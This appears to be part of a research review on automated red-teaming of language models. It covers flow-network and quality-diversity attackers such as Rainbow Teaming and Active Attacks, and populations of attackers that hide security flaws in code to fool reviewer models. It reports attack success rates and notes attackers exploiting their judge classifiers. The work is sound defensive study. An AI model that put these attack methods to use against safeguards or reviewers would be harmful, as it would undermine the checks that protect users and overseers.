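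This wasn't enough against models with safety training, where few attacks earn much reward. Against Gemma-2b-it, a 2-billion-parameter chat model, the flow-network attacker succeeded only 11.6% of the time. Lee and colleagues therefore added a second stage. They saved every first-stage attack that passed thresholds for both harmfulness and naturalness, then went back to the original attacker and trained it to reproduce the saved attacks, weighting each equally. The success rate rose to 85.2%. In a similar run against Llama-2-7b-chat, the second stage took about two hours, compared with almost 42 for the first.

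The second stage depends on the first stage finding attacks worth saving. Against Llama-2-7b-chat, the flow network collected 9,021 attacks that passed the thresholds, while an attacker trained with Hong and colleagues' novelty reward collected none. The original study of that reward reported 196 successes, but it used a different classifier to decide what counted as harmful.

Zhao, Xu and colleagues object that matching the reward distribution gives the attacker no incentive to look for kinds of attack it has never found. They point out that the method relies on 3,003 prompts from existing attack collections to get started.

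### What happened to the targets

An attacker trained with the two-stage method against Gemma-2b-it succeeded 23% to 77% of the time on ten other chat models it had not been trained against. An attacker trained only to maximize success had a success rate of 98.5% on Gemma-2b-it and 90.8% on one of the other models, but 0% on the remaining nine, because it wrote nearly identical prompts fitted to its target.

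Lee and colleagues also tested whether training on the attacks made a target harder to fool. They fine-tuned copies of Gemma-2b-it to refuse 1,024 attacks from each method, then attacked every copy with every method. The copy trained on the two-stage attacks was the most robust to the other attackers trained by reinforcement learning. None of the other copies could withstand the two-stage attacks. Scores on six general benchmarks hardly changed, but such benchmarks don't measure whether a model has started to refuse harmless requests that resemble attacks.

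But flow networks can also narrow their range of attacks. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, blame two features of the original method. Its estimate of Z is unreliable when the number of possible attacks is enormous, and a bad estimate can push the attacker toward a few high-reward outputs. Its naturalness factor also confines the attacker to text that the base model was already likely to write.

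Their loss avoids Z by comparing two attacks at a time:

(log[π(x₁)/π(x₂)] − log[R(x₁)/R(x₂)])².

Z would appear in both probabilities, so it cancels. The method skips pairs with nearly equal rewards because the difference may be noise in the target's replies. It also replaces the naturalness factor with a pass-or-fail test based on each attack's least likely tokens, which removes gibberish without favoring ordinary prose.

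Kwon and colleagues used 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models as attacker and target. They drew 1,024 attacks from each method and grouped the successful ones by embedding similarity.

| Attacker | Groups of successful attacks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Success reward only | 3 | 91.7% |
| Success plus novelty | 4 | 36.8% |
| Original flow network | 18 | 93.8% |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 134 | 92.6% |

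Much of the improvement came from the new test for naturalness. In a separate comparison, this test raised the number of groups from 14 to 67 with the original loss. The pairwise loss with the old naturalness factor produced only 20. Together, the two changes produced 108, and skipping noisy pairs brought the total to 121.

The groups are still based on embeddings, so some may differ only in subject or wording. A cross-attack test avoids this problem by training one copy of the target on each method's attacks, then attacking each copy with the other method. Stable-GFlowNet succeeded 22.5% of the time against the copy trained on the original flow network's attacks, while the original succeeded 0.03% of the time against the copy trained on Stable-GFlowNet's. This is evidence that Stable-GFlowNet produces more varied attacks and a more robust target, although both models were small.

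### Retraining the target during the search

An attacker has little reason to leave an exploit that keeps paying. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, remove that reason by training the target on the attacks found so far. The reward in round k is

Rₖ(x) = π₀(x) · exp(Tₖ(x)/β),

where Tₖ(x) is the average probability that the current target's reply is harmful. Only T changes from round to round.

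Suppose that two equally natural kinds of attack have T values of 0.9 and 0.5. With β = 0.1, the attacker should write the first kind about 55 times as often as the second. If training the target then lowers the first kind's T to 0.05 and leaves the second's at 0.5, the attacker should write the second kind about 90 times as often as the first, even without a reward for novelty.

The loop works as follows:

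1. The attacker trains against the current target with the flow-network loss. Every attack that the classifier scores above a threshold goes into a permanent collection.
2. After a fixed number of steps, the target writes a refusal to each attack in the collection, under an instruction to refuse, and trains on these examples.
3. The attacker returns to its original weights, and the experimenters empty its replay buffer but keep the collection.
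4. After five rounds, a fresh attacker learns to reproduce attacks from the whole collection, and the final target trains on 1,024 of its attacks.

Resetting the attacker to its original weights keeps it from repeating exploits that no longer work. In one setup, training the target further added 78 minutes to about 22.5 hours.

Tava found that retraining the defender delayed an attacker's narrowing but didn't prevent it. But that attacker kept its weights throughout, and each round's training data came only from recent attacks. In Active Attacks, each round's attacker may well be narrow, and the variety comes from combining the attacks they all found.

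Active Attacks is the closest of these methods to verifier training, because its loop is structured much like the prover-verifier game of Kirchner and colleagues. Unlike Active Attacks, the game also trains the verifier on correct solutions, which limits false rejections.

### What the 400-fold gain means

Yun and colleagues report that Active Attacks achieved a relative gain of more than 400 times over the ordinary flow network in a cross-attack test on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model. Active Attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time against the copy trained on the flow network's attacks, while the flow network succeeded 0.07% of the time against the copy trained on attacks from Active Attacks.

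The ratio of these rates makes the advantage look more precisely measured than it is. With about 1,000 attacks per run, 0.07% is less than one success per run, and the 31.28% has a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points over three runs. Averaged over all four chat models in the study, the rates are 28.14% and 0.24%, a ratio of about 117. For one of the four models, the lower rate was zero, so the ratio is undefined.

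The absolute rates are more informative. The table shows attack success averaged over the four models. Each row is a target trained on one method's attacks, and each column is an attacker.

| Target trained on | Success reward only | Success plus novelty | Flow network | Active Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 92.2% | 81.5% | 96.6% | 88.8% |
| Success reward only | 0.0% | 17.0% | 37.2% | 55.0% |
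| Success plus novelty | 13.4% | 0.0% | 39.2% | 48.5% |
| Flow network | 6.6% | 16.4% | 2.1% | 28.1% |
| Active Attacks | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

The target trained on attacks from the novelty-rewarded attacker blocked all of that attacker's attempts, but it still failed on 39% of the flow network's attacks and almost half of those from Active Attacks. The novelty reward did little to prevent this narrow patching, since the target trained on attacks from an attacker rewarded only for success had similar failure rates.

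The target trained on Active Attacks resisted every attacker in the table. It blocked more of the flow network's attacks than the target trained on the flow network's own attacks. The collection also protected nine other chat models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, against attacks developed on the small Qwen model. Only 0.6% to 2.5% of the attacks in the test mixture succeeded against them.

### New subjects or new weaknesses?

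The attacks found by Active Attacks vary mainly in subject. Yun and colleagues found that attacks could have high embedding distance and still be narrow, so they sorted attacks by the kind of harm involved, such as violence or invasion of privacy. The attacks they print from the novelty-rewarded attacker against the Qwen model are all about breaking into or disrupting networks, while those from Active Attacks cover six of the classifier's 11 categories. Covering more subjects can expose a real weakness in a chat model, which may have learned to refuse some subjects and not others. But a direct question on a new subject is not a new way of getting past a safeguard, and a verifier of mathematics has no forbidden subjects.

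Some of the attacks also seem to exploit the classifier instead of the chat model. For example, one attack that counted as successful is an ordinary question about how to treat tetanus, which the classifier labeled as specialized advice. A target trained to refuse that question would do better on the test but be less useful. Yun and colleagues found no loss on six general benchmarks, but again, these benchmarks don't measure refusals of harmless questions.

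Testing attacks on other models doesn't show how varied the attacks are either. In *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI tested attacks from an early run of its automated attacker against several defenders. Some of the attacks did not transfer well, and OpenAI concluded that the attacker had found different strategies for different models. But an attacker with only one exploit for each model could produce the same result. In the study by Lee and colleagues, the narrowest attacker was also among the worst at transferring.

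## What does a quality-diversity archive of attacks add?

An archive keeps the best attack found of each kind, so a search doesn't abandon the weaker kinds once one exploit starts to dominate. A weak attack of one kind can also become the starting point for a strong attack of another. In the best-known study with language models, a chat model trained on such archives resisted nearly all the attacks in other archives built the same way, but 39% of the attacks from a new search still succeeded against it. The attacks in an archive vary only in the features its designer chose, which may not match the target's weaknesses. This evidence comes from chat models, and none of the studies behind it built an archive against a verifier or reward model.

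### Searching for novelty alone

Quality-diversity search grew out of work on simulated robots. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), Lehman and Stanley evolved small neural networks that steer a robot through a maze. A search that scores robots by how close they end up to the goal, the obvious measure of progress, gets stuck if the maze has dead ends near the goal. A robot that drives into one scores well, and the search discards its descendants because they would have to score worse for a while before they could do better. Lehman and Stanley call this problem "deception" and use "stepping stones" for the intermediate solutions that eventually lead to the goal.

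Their alternative, novelty search, ignores the goal and rewards a robot for stopping somewhere new. The reward is

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ),

which is the average distance between the robot's final position and those of its k nearest neighbors among current and earlier robots. In the harder of two mazes, novelty search reached the goal in 39 of 40 runs, while the search that rewarded closeness to the goal reached it in only three. Choosing parents at random did about as well as rewarding closeness, with four successes.

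Novelty search worked partly because the maze's walls limited where a robot could stop. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of the outer walls, novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, because a robot could always stop somewhere new in the empty space outside. A language model has even more ways to produce something new but useless. For example, the attackers that Wen and colleagues rewarded for variety added irrelevant questions to the same injection.

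### How MAP-Elites works

Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, combined the search for variety with a measure of quality. In their algorithm, MAP-Elites, the designer chooses a way to score solutions and a few features of interest, such as a robot's height and weight. Dividing each feature into ranges produces a grid of cells, which is the archive. The algorithm places some random solutions in the grid and then repeats four steps:

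1. Pick a filled cell at random and use its solution as the parent.
2. Make a changed copy of the parent.
3. Score the copy and measure its features to find its cell.
4. Store the copy if that cell is empty or if the copy scores higher than the cell's current holder. Otherwise, discard it.

A solution competes only with the one already in its cell, so a poor solution survives as long as it is the best found for that cell. It is also as likely as any other stored solution to be the next parent, so a poor solution in one cell can lead to a good one in another.

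Mouret and Clune checked whether this happens in an experiment that evolved neural networks to recognize patterns. Most solutions had parents in nearby cells, but when they traced the full ancestry of four solutions, it often passed through distant parts of the grid. MAP-Elites also filled more cells than a conventional evolutionary search, and its best solution was better. The paper is a preliminary draft, and they planned to redo the experiments.

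### A nine-cell archive for a verifier

An archive of attacks on a mathematics verifier might sort wrong solutions by three types of error and three styles of presentation. The score of each attack is the probability that the verifier accepts it. A solution that turns out to be correct scores zero, because accepting it would not be a mistake. After some searching, the archive might look like this:

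| | Terse | Step by step | Textbook style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops one step short | 0.9 | 0.7 | empty |
| Gives the wrong unit | 0.4 | empty | 0.2 |
| Misreads the problem | 0.4 | empty | empty |

Coverage is the share of cells that are filled, here 5/9, or 56%. The quality-diversity score, which Pugh, Soros and Stanley (2016) use in *Quality Diversity*, is the sum of the scores of all the cells, with empty cells counted as zero. Here it is 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 2.6, out of a possible 9.

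Suppose the algorithm now picks the weakest attack, the textbook-style solution with the wrong unit. It keeps the style but replaces the unit error with a misreading, and the verifier accepts the result with probability 0.8. The new attack fills an empty cell, which raises coverage to 67% and the quality-diversity score to 3.4. A search that kept only its best attack would have discarded the parent. The algorithm would discard a terse solution that stops short and scores 0.85, because the attack already in that cell scores 0.9, even though 0.85 is higher than the score in every other cell.

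The two measures need to be read together. Three attacks that score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 also add up to 2.6, but they cover only a third of the grid. A full grid can also contain many failures. In three of Pugh and colleagues' 20 MAP-Elites runs on a simple maze, robots filled all 1,024 cells, but many of them had never left the main dead end. Those runs reached between 41% and 77% of the maximum quality-diversity score, while most of the others reached over 90%.

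### Rainbow Teaming

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) used MAP-Elites to search for attacks on chat models. Its archive had 100 cells, one for each combination of ten categories of harm and ten attack styles, such as role play and misspellings.

The system picks a parent from the archive and chooses a cell for the new attack, favoring cells whose current attacks are weak. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model rewrites the parent to fit that cell, changing the category of harm first and then the style. The system discards the result if its wording is too close to the parent's. Otherwise, the target answers the new attack, and a judge (the same Llama 2 model with different instructions) compares this answer with the answer to the cell's current attack. The archive keeps the attack that drew the more harmful answer in that cell.

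Unlike MAP-Elites, this procedure doesn't measure which cell a new attack belongs in. It assumes that the rewriting model followed its instructions. This avoids classifier errors, but an attack stored under "role play" might be something else.

After 2,000 iterations of the search, about 92% of the attacks in the archives worked against two Llama chat models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, by GPT-4's judgment. The figure was 98% against two less protected models, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. The search did worse when it wrote every attack from scratch or when it rewrote attacks only within their own cells. Moving attacks between cells therefore helped, as the idea of stepping stones predicts.

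In another experiment, the archive held trivia questions that a small Llama 2 model answered wrongly, sorted by topic, question word and length. The search filled 97% of the archive's cells with an average score of 0.91, compared with 90% and 0.79 when it wrote each question from scratch. This is closer to work on verifiers because it concerns mistakes rather than harmful content, but the target model had to answer questions, whereas a verifier judges answers.

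### Training on the archive and attacking again

Samvelyan and colleagues then tested whether the archives could make a model safer. They built 15 archives, with 1,500 attacks in total, against the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. A larger Llama 2 model wrote refusals to the attacks in 12 of the archives, and the researchers fine-tuned the smaller model on these refusals. The table shows attack success rates before and after fine-tuning.

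| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks from the other three archives | 92% | 0.3% |
| PAIR, a different automated attack | 14% | 0% |
| New Rainbow Teaming search | 92% | 39% |

The apparent near-complete repair in the first row mainly shows that the model learned to refuse more attacks of the kind it had trained on, because the three held-out archives came from the same kind of search against the same untrained model. The new search could adapt to the retrained model and look for attacks that still worked.

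That search used the same grid, and the training data had included attacks from every cell, so the remaining weaknesses did not come from unfamiliar categories. The new search still found working attacks in about 39 of the 100 cells, so training on attacks from a cell does not always remove the weakness there. The drop from 92% to 39% is nevertheless a substantial improvement. Samvelyan and colleagues expected further rounds to lower the rate, though they ran only one.

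The experiment doesn't show how much the archive's variety contributed, because the researchers didn't train another copy of the target on an equal number of attacks from a narrower attacker. They also trained the target only on refusals. Its scores on two general benchmarks and a measure of helpfulness fell only slightly, but the researchers didn't measure how often it refused harmless requests.

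Samvelyan (2024) reports in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* that Meta used the method to help test and improve the safety of its Llama 3 models.

### Several attackers that share an archive

In Rainbow Teaming, the model that writes the attacks stays fixed, and the archive is the final product. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* instead uses an archive to train attackers. It divides 11 attack styles among four small GPT-2 models. The archive has 154 cells, one for each pairing of an attack style with one of 14 categories of harm.

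At each training step, an attacker receives a cell to aim for, with harm category c and style s. Its reward is the average, over the target's replies, of

P(category is c) × P(style is s) × P(reply is unsafe),

where other language models estimate the three probabilities. If an attack has probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9, it earns 0.36. If it is just as harmful but almost certainly in the wrong style, with a style probability of 0.05, it earns only 0.036. An attacker therefore can't do well by repeating its favorite exploit whatever cell it is given.

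Every 400 steps, the system reassigns the styles so that each attacker mostly gets styles it already tends to write in. The attackers learn with the flow-network loss of Lee and colleagues, and about half of their training steps use attacks stored in the archive. Each cell of the archive holds many attacks. When a cell is full, a new attack can replace only the weakest one in that cell, so one successful kind of attack can't crowd the others out of the stored training data.

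The table shows the quality-diversity score, out of 154, and the coverage for three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

| Method | Llama 3.1 | Gemma 2 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 32.1 (40%) | 53.2 (66%) | 60.0 (46%) |
| One attacker, rewarded for success | 64.2 (58%) | 63.9 (58%) | 81.2 (68%) |
| One flow-network attacker | 80.2 (74%) | 77.0 (75%) | 101.3 (80%) |
| Four attackers with an archive | 102.2 (96%) | 93.9 (98%) | 130.2 (98%) |

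On average, the four attackers scored 26% higher than the single flow-network attacker and covered 28% more cells, both in relative terms. Coverage rose by 18 to 23 percentage points.

Nearly all of the improvement came from filling more cells. Against Llama 3.1, the average filled cell scored about 0.69 with four attackers and 0.70 with one flow-network attacker. The four attackers therefore found more kinds of attacks, but their attacks were no more effective on average. The training was designed to produce this variety, and it gave the four attackers an advantage on this test because only they had been rewarded for reaching particular cells. When the researchers relabeled the styles with a different language model, the four attackers' scores fell by 2% to 10%, but they kept their lead.

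The researchers tested the parts of the method separately on smaller targets. Using several attackers worked better than using one, even without an archive. Storing their attacks in an archive improved the results further, and so did rewarding each attacker for reaching its assigned cell. But the researchers did not train a target on these attacks, so it is unknown whether attacks from the additional cells would have made a target more robust.

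### When cells don't match weaknesses

Suppose the verifier in the nine-cell example accepts almost any solution that ends by claiming to have checked the answer. A search could add this claim to all nine kinds of wrong solution and fill the grid with high scores. Coverage would be 100%, but every attack would exploit the same weakness.

One cell can also hide several weaknesses. Reading "three times as many" as "three more" and overlooking a condition in the problem would both be filed as misreadings. The verifier might need a separate repair for each, but MAP-Elites would keep only the attack with the higher score. Other errors may not fit the grid. A solution that relies on an invented theorem belongs in none of the nine cells, so the search doesn't reward finding one. Training the verifier on the attacks in one cell and then testing it on attacks from the other cells would show which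 cells share a weakness.

When Samvelyan and colleagues turned off Rainbow Teaming's rule against copying a parent attack's wording, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but the overlap in wording within the archive rose from 0.42 to 0.79. The search had reused its most effective attacks in many cells. The rule prevents near-copies, but it wouldn't stop the search from rewording the same exploit for each cell.

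Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, argues that the best solutions in different cells are likely to have much in common, as successful species do in nature. He proposes using this similarity to speed up the search, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to find separate weaknesses. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* assigns whole styles to its attackers because a style that works for one category of harm usually transfers easily to others. Its 154 cells may therefore represent far fewer than 154 separate weaknesses.

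Badly chosen features can also make a search less effective. Pugh and colleagues compared searches that sorted robots by where they stopped with ones that used the directions the robots had faced along the way. A robot can face every combination of directions without getting any closer to the goal. On two difficult mazes, the searches that used only direction made less progress than an ordinary search for the goal. Sorting attacks on a verifier by presentation style could be equally unhelpful if style has little effect on which wrong solutions the verifier accepts.

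### Richer and changing features

A simple improvement is to store more than one attack in each cell. *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) keeps every attack that scores above a threshold. It collected 10,418 distinct attacks against one 8-billion-parameter model, while the original design can hold only 100. In the verifier example, this would preserve both kinds of misreading. But the features stay fixed, so an error that fits none of the cells would still be missing.

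The comparison with Rainbow Teaming, the original method, is less clear. In Dang and colleagues' rerun, it succeeded 3% to 14% of the time against Gemma 2, depending on the starting prompts, compared with 40% to 87% for RainbowPlus. But they used a 3-billion-parameter model to rewrite the attacks, while Samvelyan and colleagues had used one with 70 billion. The success of an archive search may therefore depend heavily on how well its model can rewrite an attack for a new cell.

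Adding features to the grid would separate more kinds of attack, but the number of cells grows quickly. With three values per feature, two features give nine cells and four give 81. Pugh and colleagues avoided this growth by keeping two separate grids and offering every new solution to both. Two grids of nine would need 18 cells, though they wouldn't guarantee an example of every combination of the four features. In the maze experiments, searches that used both sets of features were among the best at finding robots that were varied and successful.

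The features could also change during the search. Samvelyan and colleagues list their fixed categories as a limitation and suggest discovering new ones automatically. One way would be to treat each entry in PIPETTE's regularly updated dictionary of strategies as a cell.

Learned categories, however, come only from attacks the search has already found, so an untried strategy has no cell. A designer who defines the grid in advance can include a cell for an error that no attack has used yet, and a search like Rainbow Teaming will keep trying to fill it. Lists of common proof errors could supply such cells for a verifier. A search could combine the two approaches by starting with cells for known errors and adding a new one whenever a successful attack fits no existing cell.

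### Mistakes by the judge

An archive also tends to accumulate failed attacks that its judge mistook for successes. Suppose a judge wrongly counts 5% of failed attacks as successes. If a search tries 20 attacks for a cell and all of them fail, the judge has a 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, chance of accepting at least one, assuming its errors are independent. The archive then stores the false success, and the search may use it as a parent for new attacks.

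Samvelyan and colleagues saw signs of this problem when they replaced the judge's comparisons with a numerical score from Llama Guard, a safety classifier. The attacks did better according to Llama Guard but worse according to GPT-4, so the search was partly exploiting the classifier. Having the judge compare two answers reduced the problem. In a test on requests for 100 specific harmful behaviors, Llama Guard counted 66 of 1,000 attacks as successful, while the benchmark's classifier counted only eight. In a test on cybersecurity, an automated judge marked every attack in the archives as successful, but human experts agreed on only 80% to 94% of them, depending on the target.

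The labels that sort attacks into cells can be wrong too. In *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, models labeled the finished attacks from a rerun of Rainbow Teaming, and the attacks covered only 40% to 66% of the cells. Some attacks may not have matched the category or style they were written for, though the rerun may also have been weaker than the original. Some features avoid this problem because a program can measure them exactly. For example, Samvelyan also built an archive of situations in which a football-playing agent performs badly and sorted them partly by the position of the ball.

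### What an archive against a verifier would need

The closest precedent for using an archive against a learned scorer comes from work on image classifiers. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014) describes unrecognizable images that classifiers labeled as familiar objects with near-certainty. According to Pugh and colleagues, MAP-Elites produced sets of these images. The evolutionary search produced different kinds of fooling images depending on which of two image encodings it used, and a method that follows the classifier's gradients produced a third kind. The weaknesses a search finds can therefore depend on how it builds and changes its solutions, as well as on the features in its grid.

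None of these studies built an archive of attacks on a reward model or a verifier of reasoning, though other researchers may have. Successful attacks would be easier to check with a mathematics verifier than with a chat model. If the problems have known answers, a program can confirm that a final answer is wrong, and the attack works if the verifier accepts it. The method would need a language model only to label the type of error and the style. Checking final answers would miss flawed reasoning that reaches the right answer, so an archive of flawed proofs would still need a reliable judge.

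The training data would also need correct solutions in every presentation style, so that the verifier learns to reject errors instead of a whole style.

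## Does a population of attackers train a better verifier than one attacker?

In the most direct test so far, a population of attackers trained a better code reviewer than a single attacker did, but only by a few percentage points. About two-thirds of the gain came from a better way of scoring each attack, not from having more attackers. Attackers that earn the same reward tend to become alike, so a population needs further pressure to stay varied. In a programming game, facing a changing series of opponents produced programs that did better against unfamiliar ones.

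### What a population can add

Attackers with different starting points may settle on different exploits. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, tested this with simulated robots. An agent learned to move the robot while an adversary disturbed its actions and earned the negative of the agent's reward. Agents trained with one adversary did well against that adversary but very badly against adversaries from other training runs. Agents trained with three adversaries, one drawn at random for each attempt, held up against adversaries from other runs too.

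Vinitsky and colleagues illustrate the problem of training against one adversary with the example of a robot that walks east in a crosswind. If the adversary always blows from the north, the robot learns to lean north and may fall when the wind changes. With several adversaries, a robot that leans one way gives an advantage to any adversary that blows from the other side.

The benefit varied between robots. When the researchers changed the friction on parts of the robots' bodies, a one-legged robot earned an average reward of 1,598 after training with three adversaries, compared with 913 after training with one. Two other robots earned only 7% and 2% more with three adversaries than with one.

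Attackers in a population can also have different jobs. AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, trained alongside "exploiter" agents that searched for strategies to beat it. Researchers call this league training. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* also divided the work by assigning styles to its four attackers.

Finally, a population can keep old opponents, so that a defender doesn't forget how to stop attacks that are no longer used. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) introduced a general method called policy-space response oracles. Each player starts with a single policy. In every round, the method trains a new policy for each player against a mixture of the opponent's existing policies and adds it to that player's set. The prover-verifier game of Kirchner and colleagues keeps a similar memory of earlier provers.

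### Why copies can converge

Vinitsky and colleagues relied on random starting weights and noise in training to make their adversaries differ. They expected the adversaries to become identical if the agent had only one way to fail. Language-model attackers usually start out much more alike, because they are copies of the same pretrained model. If one exploit works slightly better than the rest, rewarding success pushes every copy toward it.

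Suppose that each of four attackers has an independent 80% chance of settling on the dominant exploit. The chance that at least one settles on something else is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. If we raise each attacker's 80% chance to 95%, the chance that at least one settles on something else falls to about 19%.

When the number of training attempts is fixed, extra attackers also have to share them, so each of four attackers gets a quarter of the practice that one would get alone. The one-legged robot's robustness increased as the number of adversaries rose to three, then generally declined as more were added. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that the adversaries had too little training, but did not confirm this.

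### Do programs that beat old opponents also beat new ones?

In self-play, programs improve by competing against each other or against their own earlier versions. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used self-play in Core War, a game in which small programs share a computer's memory and try to make each other crash. GPT-4.1 mini wrote and modified the programs. Within each round, MAP-Elites sorted the programs by how much memory they covered and how many parallel processes they started.

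The researchers first evolved a separate program against each of 294 programs written by people. Together, the evolved programs beat or tied with 96.3% of the human ones. But the average evolved program beat or tied with only 27.9% of them, so each was mostly specialized to its own opponent.

They then ran self-play over many rounds, evolving each new program against the champions of earlier rounds. Across 96 runs, champions from later rounds beat or tied a growing share of 317 human-written programs that they had not trained against.

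It is less clear that they needed a growing set of opponents, because the share rose even when each new program faced only the previous champion. Facing more of the earlier champions mainly reduced cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. There were 77% fewer cycles when programs faced up to ten earlier champions instead of one. But even the runs with only one opponent started each round's search from all the earlier champions, so they still drew on earlier rounds. Later champions also had more rounds of search behind them, which may explain part of their improvement.

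Champions from separate runs also became more alike in which human programs they did well against, while their source code remained as varied as before. The effect was weak and showed up only in averages over many runs. Still, a population of attackers could similarly write varied attacks that all exploit the same weakness.

*Foundation Model Self-Play* (Dharna, Lu and Clune, 2025) compared several kinds of self-play in which a language model writes the competing programs. The simplest kept one program per side, while a quality-diversity version kept an archive of varied programs for each side. In a game of tag between a fast car and a slower but more agile opponent, the archive version had the highest combined score for quality and variety, but the best programs from each method showed no statistically significant differences.

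The second game is closer to attacks on a verifier. Attackers try to extract a password from GPT-4o-mini, and defenders write its instructions and the filters on its input and output. The methods that used feedback found attacks that beat the first six of seven built-in defenses. None beat the seventh, which combines the filters from four of the others.

The language model then wrote new defenses, which also had to answer harmless questions correctly. Within ten iterations, every method, including a baseline that received no feedback, had produced defenses that stopped all 18 attackers chosen from the earlier search. But Dharna and colleagues tested the defenses only on attackers they already had. A defense could pass this test by patching narrowly against those attackers, and only a new search against the new defenses could rule that out.

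### A population against a code reviewer

In *Peer Pressure*, Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained a population of four attackers against a population of four verifiers. The verifiers review changes to real software and judge whether each change introduces a security flaw. Each attacker and verifier is an adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 coding model.

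The training software is a web application for managing bookmarks. The attacker receives part of its code, a development task, a change that already completes the task, and a kind of flaw, such as a database query that an outsider can manipulate. It must add the flaw to the change in a way that is hard to notice. In 30% of cases, the attacker must make a harmless edit instead.

The system then builds the software in an isolated container, runs its tests and tries a known exploit. The attacker's reward is

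R = F(1 − q).

F is 1 if the software builds and passes its tests, the change still completes its task, and the exploit works (or, for a harmless edit, fails). Otherwise F is 0. q is the average confidence in the correct label across the four reviewers, whose weights are frozen. If their confidences are 0.35, 0.28, 0.44 and 0.21, then q is 0.32 and a valid attack earns 0.68.

Attackers of chat models often earn reward for fooling the classifier that judges whether the attack succeeded. For attacks on code, running the exploit removes much of this problem. Pahwa and colleagues checked 600 code changes both by running them and with a tool that analyzes code without running it. The tool wrongly flagged 18.3% of the changes that no exploit could trigger.

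Attackers also get a higher reward for a harmless edit when the reviewers suspect it, so they learn to write harmless edits that look suspicious. This gives the reviewers practice at avoiding false rejections.

A reviewer's reward is

R = [½(1 − (1 − p)²) − λE] / π,

where p is its confidence in the correct label and E is 1 for a false rejection and 0 otherwise. π is the share of training cases with that label, 0.7 for flawed changes and 0.3 for clean ones. Dividing by π stops a reviewer from doing well simply by rejecting everything. The penalty λ rises when the false rejection rate exceeds 10%.

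### Comparing attackers on the same task

Flaws are easier to hide in some tasks than in others, so an attacker's raw reward depends partly on its task. A common method subtracts the average reward of the whole batch, but this average mixes easy and hard tasks. In the invented example below, the average is 0.5.

| | Reward | Compared with the batch average | Compared with the peer |
|---|---|---|---|
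| Easy task, attacker 1 | 0.7 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Easy task, attacker 2 | 0.9 | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| Hard task, attacker 1 | 0.1 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Hard task, attacker 2 | 0.3 | −0.2 | +0.2 |

Comparing each attack with the batch average reinforces the worse attack on the easy task and discourages the better attack on the hard one. Comparing the two attackers on each task corrects both mistakes.

Pahwa and colleagues make this comparison with two attackers at a time. Both receive the same code, task and kind of flaw, and face the same frozen reviewers. Each attacker's advantage is its reward minus the other's. The reviewers train the same way, in pairs that judge the same change.

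Group relative policy optimization also compares attempts at the same task, but all the attempts come from one model. If the budget allows two attempts per task, experimenters can let one attacker try twice or two attackers try once each.

### Evicting the weakest member

All the attackers start as identical copies, and so do the reviewers. At first, two attackers given the same task behave differently only because of random sampling, and training gradually reinforces those differences.

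Every 50 rounds, the system replaces the least fit attacker and the least fit reviewer, each with an altered copy of a strong member or a blend of two strong members. Fitness combines a member's results against its opponents with a bonus for being unlike its most similar peer. The bonus affects only which members survive, not the training reward.

For attackers, the bonus depends on six features of how they hide flaws:

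- the cover story, such as a bug fix
- whether the change is spread over several places
- how much harmless editing surrounds the flaw
- how far user input travels before it reaches the dangerous operation
- what happens to existing safety checks
- whether the code follows the project's usual style

### Where the improvement came from

The researchers tested the reviewers on four applications that were not in the training data, written in three programming languages. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed changes rejected and the share of clean changes accepted. Guessing would score 50%.

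| Training | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 59.3% |
| One attacker and one reviewer | 61.4% |
| Four separate pairs, with the reviewers voting | 62.2% |
| Population, two attempts by the same model compared | 62.4% |
| Population, compared with the batch average | 62.5% |
| Population, peers compared, no eviction or diversity bonus | 63.6% |
| Full method | 64.8% |

Apart from the vote, every result comes from a single reviewer, so the full method's advantage doesn't come from combining several opinions.

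The full method beat the single pair by 3.4 points. Moving from one pair to a population, while still using the batch average, added 1.1 points, and comparing peers on the same task added the other 2.3. Adaptation also mattered, since a reviewer trained against a fixed attacker reached only 60.8%.

The peer comparison may not need peers that differ much. The same-model comparison, in which one attacker tried each task twice, covered only 250 distinct tasks, while attackers compared with peers covered 500 each. When Pahwa and colleagues doubled the same-model budget so that it also covered 500 tasks, accuracy rose from 62.4% to 64.4%, which was not significantly different from the full method's 64.8%. The extra budget could have helped in other ways, but the result suggests that covering more tasks explains most of the full method's advantage over the same-model comparison.

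The study lacks an important run with a single attacker and a single reviewer that uses a fair comparison on each task. Its single pair used the batch average, and its same-model comparison used a population. Many of the attackers in earlier sections already train with group relative policy optimization, so they might gain less from this method.

The population's contribution also varied with the task. The researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter reviewer to search whole repositories for known flaws, and another model to screen prompts for a chat model.

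| Test | Single pair | Population, batch average | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on code changes (higher is better) | 61.4% | 62.5% | 64.8% |
| Reported flaws found, out of 172 (higher is better) | 14 | 16 | 18 |
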